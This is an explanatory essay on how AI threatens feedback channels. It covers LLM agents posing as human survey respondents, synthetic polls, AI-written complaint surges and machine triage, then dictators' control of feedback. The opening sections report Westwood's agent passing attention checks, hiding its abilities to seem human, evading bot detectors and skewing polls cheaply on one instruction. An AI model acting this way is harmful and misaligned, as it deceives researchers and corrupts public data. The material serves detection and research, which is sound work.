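In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building a synthetic respondent, an AI agent that completes a survey while posing as a person. One part of the software reads each page, including pictures and videos, and enters the answers. It pauses for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and types one key at a time with occasional typos.

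The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. Before each survey it receives a randomly drawn persona with an age, race, education, income, party and home state. It also keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones fit them. One 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up.

Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent made 10 mistakes in the 6,000 attention checks among the study's 43,800 evaluations, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7 percent of tasks that would have exposed unusual abilities, such as reciting the Constitution. It hid its knowledge of state capitals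 less well, getting about 75 percent of them right, which is more than most people could.

Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions was enough to bias its answers. With no political instruction, 38 percent of the personas preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That rose to 97 percent when Westwood told the agent to favour Republicans and fell to 1 percent when he told it to favour Democrats. The personas still reported their assigned parties, so checking the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have revealed the bias.

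Agents can distort research even without such an instruction. In a repeat of an experiment on whether Americans would rather attack a non-democracy than a democracy, the agent usually inferred the researchers' hypothesis correctly. Its answers then showed an effect more than 20 percentage points larger than real people's answers did.

Westwood collected most of these answers by questioning the model directly, bypassing the slower software that fills in forms. He showed separately that the full system could complete a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey website, but he did not enter it in a commercial panel.

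### Thirty-one false answers

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents. At about five cents per completed survey, 52 false responses would cost $2.60.

In a poll of 1,500 people where one candidate leads 49% to 47%, 735 support the leader and 705 support the other candidate. Adding 31 false responses for the trailing candidate reverses the lead, 736 to 735. In general, reversing a lead this way requires more false responses than the sample size multiplied by the lead, here 1,500 × 0.02 = 30.

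Weighting can make this easier or harder, depending on who the agents pretend to be. The table assumes that the real members of each group split 49 to 47, like everyone else.

| Situation | False responses needed |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 31 |
| Agents join a group that is 20% of the population but 10% of the sample | 17 |
| Agents join a group that is 10% of the population but 20% of the sample | 74 |
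| Average of ten unweighted polls, with agents in five of them | 62 in each of the five |

An operator who knows which groups a panel lacks can therefore get almost twice the effect from each agent. Mercer found that bogus respondents already disproportionately often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are looking for such people.

Averaging across polls dilutes an attack on some of them, but the attacker can respond by adding more agents. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls and found that fewer than 30 false responses in each of five of them could make a narrow lead look like a statistical tie.

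Reversing a 2-point lead is a fairly easy test, however. In a poll of 1,500, the margin of error on the lead is about 5 points, so if the true lead is 2 points, roughly one in five polls with no fake responses will show the wrong candidate ahead. Sensible readers would already call such a race close. Westwood estimated that an operator would need 55 to 97 fake responses to produce a false lead larger than the margin of error. Averaging ten polls with no fake responses cuts the risk of naming the wrong leader to less than 1 percent, but averaging does not remove the bias from agents that all favour the same side.

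Presidential elections also attract far more polls than most subjects do. If only one poll covers a hospital closure or a furnace rule, there is no polling average to correct it. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, about a mysterious company that published and then retracted invented results, notes that even some elections, such as midterm primaries, may have few reliable, independent polls. The case also shows that someone who wants a false poll result can simply make one up.

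How a panel recruits its members matters more than weighting or averaging. Westwood considers open-enrolment surveys the most vulnerable and polls based on random addresses or telephone numbers probably immune. An operator would have to create accounts and then wait for the pollster to select them. If each account had a 3 percent chance of being invited to a given poll, getting 31 agents into it would take about 1,030 accounts. That is far more work than one would expect from the price of five cents, although the accounts could earn money from other surveys in the meantime.

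Pew makes a similar comparison of earnings from fraud. Five bot accounts that each completed 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 a survey could bring in $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own panel take fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so a cheat could make about $22 a month.

### How many respondents are machines?

Many survey takers use AI to write some of their answers, but far fewer seem to let it complete the whole survey. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI help in fewer than 10 percent of responses on Prolific, a research panel, and in more than 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The study had only 250 participants and collected its data in July and August 2025. No participant appeared to use an agent that controls a browser. On Prolific, merely asking people not to use AI seemed to stop them.

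Two larger studies from 2026 looked for agents that take surveys by themselves. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent on every other platform. The flagged responses were also of poor quality, which suggests they came from simple scripts rather than language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers harmed the data several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers did.

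Stephanie Chen and colleagues report less reassuring results in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. On seven platforms, between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. If people online failed at the same rate as those tested in person, and every agent failed, agents would make up about 4 percent of participants on the best platform and 40 percent on the worst. But people may be more careless at home than in front of a researcher, or may ask a chatbot for help, so the true shares could be lower.

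Gordon's figures also need some caution. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific paid for the study and supplied its detector. In a trial, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. The trial provides little evidence of how well the detector would catch an agent built to evade it.

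Taken together, the studies suggest that autonomous agents were rare on well-run panels in early 2026, but even a small number could change which side leads in a close poll. If 1% of 1,500 respondents were agents and all 15 favoured the same side, they could reverse a lead of just under 1 point. Agents that take surveys for money have no reason to favour the same side, but agents run by a political operator would.

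### Cheaper agents and imperfect detectors

The numbers may be low because building an agent took skill and running it cost money. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (September 2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested whether this is still true. They had nine agents each take the same survey 40 times. Three of the agents combined a freely available model with a free browser extension and ran on a single powerful desktop computer, so the only running cost was electricity. The other six cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

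The free agents did about as well as the commercial ones but failed different checks. Two commercial agents failed Google's reCAPTCHA test every time, and another two were always detected because they pasted text. The free agents never pasted and usually passed reCAPTCHA, but they always followed one instruction hidden from human readers. A determined operator could probably fix that weakness. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people, and the free agents' writing was the least human. The researchers ran these tests in January and February 2026 and did not train the agents to evade detection, so newer agents may do better.

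Software that detects AI writing struggles with short survey answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on three surveys from before language models were common, with AI responses added to the human ones. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

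The best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 when AI wrote each answer from the question alone. When an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, the best detector in each test scored 0.61 on average. But the agents behaved differently from people over a whole survey. In one survey, they filled in about ten optional answers, while people filled in two. In another, their answers varied half as much in length as people's did. Wang and colleagues combined four such clues and raised the average score to 0.75.

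The combined method is still too weak to protect a close poll. When set to reject 5 percent of real people, it caught 28 percent of the agents. In the poll of 1,500 with 31 agents, it would remove about 9 agents and 75 real people, and the agents' operator could compensate by sending about 40. The method also needs several written answers from each person, which polls made up mostly of multiple-choice questions don't collect.

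### The polling industry's reply

Survey researchers have argued that Westwood showed much less than his title suggests. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who use AI to help with answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that survive inside a panel without human help. They argue that Westwood demonstrated that an agent could complete a survey, but that his warning about the whole field requires agents that can survive in panels. Rothschild and colleagues disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

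Gordon argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that companies such as Prolific can check a participant's identity, device and history over months, and that fraud pays too little to justify the risk of a ban. Gordon also notes that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people. According to Bradley in *AI agent debate open letter*, Prolific is confident enough to promise customers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent.

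The critics are right that nobody has publicly shown an agent going undetected for long in a well-guarded panel. But their point about money applies only to people seeking a profit. A government or campaign that wanted to change a poll's results could afford to run accounts at a loss and have them answer honestly for months before using them to skew the results.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because each side has withheld something outsiders would need. Westwood withheld the scripts that submit answers, to prevent misuse. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not given outside researchers its detector. Gordon has publicly invited him to run the agent against Prolific's checks.

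### Polls without people

A pollster can also use AI openly in place of respondents. In "silicon sampling", a language model receives descriptions of imaginary people and predicts how each would answer. Readers of the results may not realise that no real people were surveyed.

In March 2026, Axios cited the company Aaru in reporting that most people trusted their own doctors and nurses. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* describes how Axios later had to add a note explaining that Aaru simulates people with AI. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, reports that around the same time the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real people, so almost a quarter of the total was artificial. 50+1 (2026), a site that collects polls, has explained why it excludes such results.

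Simulated polls can come close to real results on familiar questions. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarises a test by the survey company Verasight in which language models missed the real figures for voting intentions and Trump's approval by 4 to 23 points. Errors for the main demographic groups averaged about 8 points, and the models almost never answered "don't know".

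*The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, later compared models' answers with those of 1,500 real adults. The models could approximate the results of the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. Neither a newer model nor more information about each person reliably helped. Verasight, which published both tests, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that simulated answers were often no better than a baseline estimate and exaggerated the differences between groups.

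In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the main American association of pollsters, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call simulated responses the riskiest core use of AI in surveys. They describe the evidence on accuracy as mixed and say researchers should always disclose how many humans took part. They see more promise in using simulations to test a questionnaire before real people receive it.

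Simulated answers can also help when researchers correct them with real ones. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Researchers then survey 500 real people and find that 52 percent support it, while the model predicts 61 percent for the same people. The model is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 51 percent. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that such a correction can give a more precise estimate than the real answers alone. The method still requires a sound sample of real people.

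Without new answers from real people, a simulated poll is least useful when something has just gone wrong. Suppose hospitals begin to falsify their waiting lists after a company has finished training its model. Real patients would start giving different answers, while the simulated patients' answers would stay the same. The poll would reveal no more about the abuse than a captured channel would. A model that could search the news might change its answers after a reporter published the story, but by then officials could read the story themselves.

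## Complaint offices, rising volume and machine reading

Unlike a pollster, who decides how many people to question, a complaints office has to deal with everyone who writes in. If falsified waiting lists anger enough patients, and a chatbot helps each of them write ten well-argued pages, the office may fail to handle their complaints properly. Filters that catch deceptive mass campaigns would not help, because the patients are real and what they write is true.

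### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day but receives 120. The backlog grows by 20 cases a day. After 50 working days it reaches 1,000 cases, and a new complaint waits ten working days. After 250 working days, about a year, the backlog is 5,000 and the wait is ten weeks. A patient who needs an operation sooner than that waits in the same queue as someone complaining about parking charges.

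Longer complaints can do as much harm as more numerous ones. If each complaint takes 20 percent longer to handle, staff who could handle 100 a day get through only 83.

| Cases arriving each day | Time per case | Cases handled each day | Daily growth of the backlog | Wait after 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Normal | 100 | 0 | None |
| 120 | Normal | 100 | 20 | 50 working days |
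| 100 | 20% longer | 83 | 17 | 50 working days |
| 120 | 20% longer | 83 | 37 | 110 working days |

The office could check for urgent cases first. Suppose this first look takes a tenth as long as handling a case. Checking all 120 new complaints then takes as long as handling 12 cases, so staff finish 88 and the backlog grows by 32 a day instead of 20. Urgent patients get help quickly, but everyone else waits longer. A first look also works less well on a ten-page complaint whose one alarming fact is on page seven.

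A campaign can cause a surge like this using only real people. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes a go-kart track at risk of losing its lease. The operators appealed for help on social media, and their supporters, aided by AI, sent 3,682 submissions containing 345,000 words. The operators boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read them. One person reading 200 words a minute could finish in about four working days, so the boast looks exaggerated unless staff also had to log and answer each submission.

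### How much of the increase comes from AI?

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest attempt to find such surges. It considered 2,288 services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a change in demand to AI. In 58 of them, the attribution came from officials. In 87 percent of the cases, AI helped people write sophisticated text with little effort. In almost all cases, people still handled the rest of the process by hand. Requests had become more complex in 90 percent of cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some German social courts, which rule on disputes over benefits, attributed much of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

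Schmitz and colleagues say that these cases can't show how much AI contributed. They selected cases where somebody had already blamed AI, and an overworked official may blame it too readily. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volume figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the companies concerned. Сизов's *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, put the increase in complaints to the bureau since ChatGPT's release at fivefold, comparing 2022 with 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives a longer history.

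| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

Complaints nearly tripled before ChatGPT existed, grew more slowly over the two years that included its release, and then roughly doubled twice. About 88 percent of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports, where the other explanations are strongest. In a statement quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the CFPB lists credit repair companies that file complaints as a business tool, influencers who urge followers to complain, and new firms that dispute accurate records to raise people's credit scores. It also mentions AI tools that act for individuals, but it does not say how much each cause contributed. Some causes are small, such as a TikTok scam about a fictitious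 settlement with the payment service Zelle, which produced roughly 15,000 complaints in two months, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*.

According to *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), Shin and Kim (2023) found that the share of CFPB complaints with signs of AI writing rose from almost nothing to about 5 percent after ChatGPT's release. Five percent of the complaints in 2023 is about 83,000. Even if AI had prompted all of them, they would account for only an eighth of the increase since 2021. The share may have been much higher by 2025, when most of the growth had happened, so AI's contribution to the fivefold rise remains unknown.

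Figures from Britain have the same weakness. Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Сизов. The separate Property Ombudsman received over 50 percent more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes this increase partly to AI, but also to housing reform and to people knowing more about their rights. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a Welsh council has noticed more social services complaints that AI probably helped to write. Some of those people would have complained anyway, so this doesn't show how many extra complaints AI caused.

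The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has also received AI-written comments. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, reports that a 2023 proposal on digital asset transactions drew 44,821 comments. Some commenters said they had used AI, and officials said it had increased the number of comments and the workload. But the IRS cannot identify AI-written comments, so nobody knows what share of the total they made up. Another proposal that year, on tax credits for clean hydrogen, drew 29,989 comments after interest groups handed out ordinary templates.

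IRS officials told GAO that they had enough staff at the time and that the comments did not substantially delay either rule. The comments therefore created extra work but did not overwhelm the agency. But staffing may not stay adequate, since the federal government has been cutting its expert workforce.

### Making it harder to complain

Some offices have begun to restrict how people can reach them. In April 2026 Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over requests for environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email and now requires a web form or post. Internal messages in TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) show that staff worried mainly about the length of appeals. One wrote that some were so long that "you are at risk of missing something". The form limits the word count and makes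 the point of an appeal easier to find.

The article describes the office as bombarded with AI material, but one official wrote that staff had not seen many such appeals, though they expected more. A spokesperson reported a significant increase in AI use in submissions but no evidence of automated appeals. Each appeal already costs €50, which discourages people from filing hundreds but doesn't encourage them to write shorter ones. Staff also recognised that anyone could paste AI text into the form, and that the change might exclude people who struggle with technology.

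Ireland's Data Protection Commission has tried a milder remedy, advising people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

Since February 2026, the CFPB has gone further by warning anyone who files a complaint not to complain about a credit report without first disputing it with the credit bureau. It also requires them to attest that what they say is true and to provide identifying personal information. According to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, the three big credit bureaus and industry groups influenced these changes by alleging that credit repair firms and AI bots were abusing the system. Consumer advocates object in NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that the changes make it harder for people with genuine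 problems to get help.

Both sides have some evidence. The CFPB agrees that credit repair firms misuse its system. But it also reports that the three bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025 with relief other than money, such as correcting a record. Many of the extra complaints may therefore have been justified, though the bureaus may also have found it cheaper to delete a disputed entry than to investigate it.

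Changing a definition can make a backlog look smaller. The CFPB now counts a complaint as backlog only after 30 days (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system*, 2026). Under that rule, the office with 120 arrivals a day could accumulate about 2,500 unhandled complaints over six months without reporting any backlog.

Governments had added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Fees and limits are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but they most discourage poor people and people with few digital skills. A €50 fee that a gas company would barely notice might make a tenant on benefits give up.

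### Software that reads what the public writes

The alternative is to read faster. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, most of which handle only one step of the work. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg article, describes two American examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

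The IRS owns older software that finds identical and nearly identical comments, but has used it on only about five proposals, partly because uploading the comments can take longer than reading them. The software also has trouble matching copies that AI has reworded. A language model could group these by meaning.

However, a label such as "support" leaves out most of what a comment contains. A pharmacist might write that she supports a rule but that its dosage table is wrong by a factor of ten. The tool could correctly mark her as a supporter, and the agency would miss the only part of her letter it needed. Sorting by sentiment treats comments like votes, although they are not votes under the law.

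Rare reports are also easy to miss, and the usual measure of accuracy doesn't show it. Suppose 20 of 10,000 comments warn of a serious danger. A tool that marks every comment as routine is right 99.8 percent of the time but misses all 20. Spot checks may not catch the problem either. If staff read a random 500 of the comments, each warning has a 5 percent chance of being included, so the chance that they see none of the 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

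Summaries are similarly biased towards whatever many people mention. GAO used a language model to find the main themes in public suggestions for the IRS's 2025–26 work plan. It identified five areas of concern, including housing affordability and digital assets, and found that the plan had projects in all five. This comparison is a fair test of whether the agency responded to common concerns, but it could not show what happened to a good idea that only one person suggested.

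Benchmarks that Schmitz and colleagues cite suggest that AI agents are getting better at tasks similar to government work, though they add that evaluating agents on government tasks remains difficult. An office could run a more direct test by adding 50 invented but realistic warnings to a real batch of complaints and counting how many reach a human reader. It could also send the same complaint in plain, angry and polished versions, because a tool that finds every warning might still favour people who write well. *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, a 2026 study, uses this second approach on language models that decide bank complaints, changing the wording but not the facts.

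American agencies have a legal reason to run such tests. They must show that they reached a rule by reasoned decision-making, and former officials warn in the Bloomberg article that courts may overturn rules if agencies can't explain what their AI did with the comments.

### Who chooses the categories?

An office that sorts complaints has to choose categories. A hospital might use "waiting times", "staff attitude" and "parking". A nurse's report that managers falsified the waiting list would probably go under "waiting times", and the monthly summary would show one more complaint about delays. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a manager who wanted to hide the fraud could do so by choosing the categories, without altering or removing any complaints.

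At the CFPB, the accused companies do some of the labelling. The CFPB forwarded 97 percent of the complaints it sent to companies in 2025 within a day, so it has little backlog. Each company then chooses how to classify its response. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud by the consumer, and one credit bureau accounted for more than 90 percent of these. They returned about 302,200 more as duplicates, with one credit bureau accounting for over 60 percent. The CFPB leaves both kinds out of its public database and also excludes the duplicates from its totals.

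Many of these labels may be right, given how many credit repair firms use the system. But they are concentrated in one company, which could have attracted far more abuse than its rivals or could be using the label more freely. An independent reviewer would have to read a sample of the returned complaints to find out.

Public comments on federal rules are easier to check than patients' complaints to a hospital, because agencies post most of the comments online. A critic who distrusts the CDC's labels can download the comments and sort them differently. Hospital complaints are confidential, so outsiders usually see only the hospital's own totals.

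### The case for AI-assisted complaints

Before chatbots, many people with good grievances never wrote. Some did not know which office to approach, and others could not write the formal letter it expected. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which describes a chatbot for Indian consumers, notes that offices there often reject complaints for reasons such as the wrong jurisdiction or unmet legal requirements. India's national consumer helpline registered about 108,000 complaints a month in 2023–24, but the people who most needed help may not have been among the callers. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. The app presumably made existing problems easier to report.

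On this view, the old volume of complaints was too low. Some governments even keep procedures difficult deliberately, to limit how many people claim their legal entitlements. An oversight body that took the resulting low volume as good news was mistaken, and a sudden rise in complaints corrects the mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients and mistreats 100 of them. At first, 20 percent of the mistreated patients and 2 percent of the others complain. AI then doubles both rates.

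| | Justified complaints | Unjustified complaints | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| With AI | 40 | 36 | 53% |

Each complaint is as likely to be justified as before, and twice as many mistreated patients have complained. But if staff can handle only 38 complaints and pick them at random, they will find about 20 justified ones, the same as before, and the other 38 people will still be waiting for an answer.

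AI may also help people win their complaints. Shin and Kim compared the outcomes of CFPB complaints that AI had probably helped to write with the outcomes of other complaints. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, reports that 56 percent of the AI-assisted complaints and 37 percent of the others won compensation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports favourable outcomes for 42.9 and 36.4 percent, perhaps because it draws on a different version of the study. People who used ChatGPT in its first months may have had stronger cases or better records than people who did not, which could explain some or all of the gap.

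An accompanying experiment avoids that problem. Shin and Kim had ChatGPT rewrite real complaints, and participants rated how likely each version was to win compensation. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Participants were guessing what companies would do, but their ratings suggest that clearer and politer writing helps even when the grievance is the same. If so, companies had been rewarding good writers, and AI offers everyone else the same advantage. It would also help people with weak cases, and readers could no longer take a carefully written letter as a sign that its author had made much effort.

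The value of extra messages depends partly on who benefits from them. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) separates requests that help only the sender, such as a benefit claim, from those that also help other people, such as a pothole report or a public request for government documents. It puts planning disputes in a third group, because one person's success is another's failure. A council that treats all three as spam would miss some reports of problems that its staff would otherwise have to find themselves.

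Watchdogs can use the same tools. Peter Beckett, who runs a website on European nicotine policy, complains that the European Commission ignores requests for documents for months and makes appeals exhausting. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (2026), he describes building an AI agent to handle the process. A Commission official might call this flooding, and a thousand such agents could well flood the Commission. But if an office relies on people giving up, requesters have to persist to get the documents.

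AI could also help outsiders understand what agencies do with this material. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation that few citizens or legislators could check. Caputo argues that AI could let courts, Congress and the public search such records easily and test the assumptions behind a decision. Agencies would have to document how they chose, tested and updated each AI system they used, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

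AI can already search and summarise records, but only those that someone has kept and released. A reader with a good model could check all 700,000 comments against the agency's explanation, but could not do the same for a hospital that discarded its patients' letters and kept only the monthly totals.

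## What governments lose when they control their own feedback

A government that silences complaints avoids some criticism but loses early warning of problems, just as a hospital that discards its patients' letters loses early warning about which wards are failing. If controlling a feedback channel leaves officials less informed, they have a selfish reason to leave it alone. Political scientists have studied this mostly in dictatorships, where control of public feedback has gone furthest.

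### The dictator's dilemma

In December 1989, four days before he died, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. Tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in 1968. This time people jeered, and a video of the event shows his shock.

*The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of Ronald Wintrobe's book on the economics of dictatorship, explains why powerful rulers make this mistake. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. One of Wintrobe's examples is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

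Repression also protects rulers, however, because police can stop a revolt. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, built a model with both effects. A ruler is popular with probability *p*, but neither he nor the opposition knows whether he is. If he is popular, people express support. If he is unpopular, they fake it with probability *q*, which rises with repression. When everyone seems to support him, the chance that he is really popular is

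*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

He can then mobilise his security forces, which is costly but always works, or trust the applause and go unprotected. The opposition challenges an unprotected ruler if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is high enough to justify the risk. In this table, which uses invented numbers, *p* is 40 percent and the opposition acts if it puts that chance above 30 percent.

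| Repression | Chance that people fake support | Chance he is popular, given apparent support | Cost of mobilising, as a share of the value of power | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 87% | 90% | The opposition believes the applause and stays home |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | He trusts the applause, the opposition doesn't, and he has a 43% chance of falling |
| Heavy | 90% | 43% | 20% | He mobilises every time |

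In this model, the most repressive ruler never falls, but he pays for security forces even when nobody is plotting against him. Ceaușescu's mistake is an example of the case in the middle row.

A partly rigged election can help such a ruler. Suppose the ruler in the middle row always wins when he is popular, and falsifies the result 57 percent of the time when he is not. A victory then makes the opposition 70 percent sure that he is popular, which is just enough to deter it. His chance of survival rises from 57 to 82 percent. This works only because he could lose. If he falsified every unfavourable result, he would win whether or not he was popular, and the opposition would ignore his victory.

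### Why opposition can appear suddenly

Kuran (1989) used the term preference falsification for people hiding their dislike of a government while the opposition seems weak. A government can look unshakeable for years and then collapse after an otherwise minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger. Kuran's examples are the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79, all of which surprised the world.

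Granovetter's model of protest shows why a ruler might see no warning of mass protest. Suppose two countries have 100 people each, and one person in each protests openly. In the first country, two of the other 99 would join once they saw 2 people protesting, one more would join at 3, another at 4, and so on up to 99. In the second, all 99 would join only once they saw 50. Both rulers see one protester until a rise in bread prices makes one of the 99 in each country willing to join a single protester. The first country then ends up with 100 protesters and the second with two.

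Kuran's theory explains surprises better than it predicts them, because nobody can measure hidden opposition in advance. Quiet countries may also be quiet because people are fairly content. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without free elections from which to learn what people want.

### Why some rulers allow criticism

Rulers also have to monitor their own officials, who can hide failures from them as well as from the public. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models a dictator who can use a free press to do this. Officials work better if newspapers might expose them, but citizens also learn from those newspapers how badly they are governed. A dictator who relies on oil revenue depends less on competent officials, so he gains less from allowing a free press.

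A test that followed countries over time found that the media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially in non-democracies. That fits the theory, although oil money can also pay for larger police forces and loyal newspapers.

In *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), the political scientist Peter Lorentzen considers how much criticism a ruler should allow. In his account, a government lets reporters investigate low-ranking officials because this improves local administration, but many such reports could show unhappy people how numerous they are and help them revolt together. The government therefore permits more reporting when society is calm and less when it is tense. Lorentzen has made a similar argument for tolerating small protests about matters such as wages, because these protests show the central government where people are angry and which local officials may be to blame.

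An extension of the model suggests that the internet can make the press less free. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrest becomes likely once people hear about more than ten scandals a year. If rumours spread two, the government can let newspapers report eight, but if the internet spreads seven, newspapers can report only three. New technology that gets bad news past censors might therefore lead a government to close channels it used to tolerate.

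### What Chinese censors removed

The best-known evidence on tolerated criticism comes from China. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compares the social media posts that censors deleted with those they left online. The researchers built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could remove any, and later checked which had disappeared.

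Censors concentrated on removing posts that could bring people together for collective action, such as a demonstration, even if the posts supported the government. Criticism of the government was not their main target, and people could often call a local official corrupt.

This is what one would expect if the government wanted information about its officials without risking a revolt. But *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) points out that private companies do much of the deleting and don't fully obey the government because they want to keep their users. Some criticism may have survived because these companies had little reason to remove it.

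Censors also accept only some kinds of criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) reports a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals in China. They tended to tolerate complaints about poor public services but to block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. They were far more likely to block a complaint about services if it also challenged the Party. A patient may therefore be able to complain that her hospital is failing, but not to blame one-party rule for it.

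The 2013 study could not count posts that people never wrote or that software blocked before publication. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 79 percent said censors had acted against them at least once, and people censored themselves more on politically sensitive subjects. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a more recent case of blocking. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but never reached the colleague.

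### Could AI make public feedback unnecessary?

With enough surveillance, a government might learn what people want without letting them speak. Patients who distrust their local hospital may travel to another city for treatment, and their train tickets and phone records will show this even if nobody complains. The government could get the benefits of a complaints office without the risk that unhappy patients find each other.

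In 2018, the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a broad version of this argument, suggesting that machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) could turn centralised information from a dictatorship's main handicap into its decisive advantage. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, predicts that language models will let China's government detect new signs of discontent in data it already holds and suppress protests before they begin. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that AI could also spare governments from relying on human informants, who have interests of their own.

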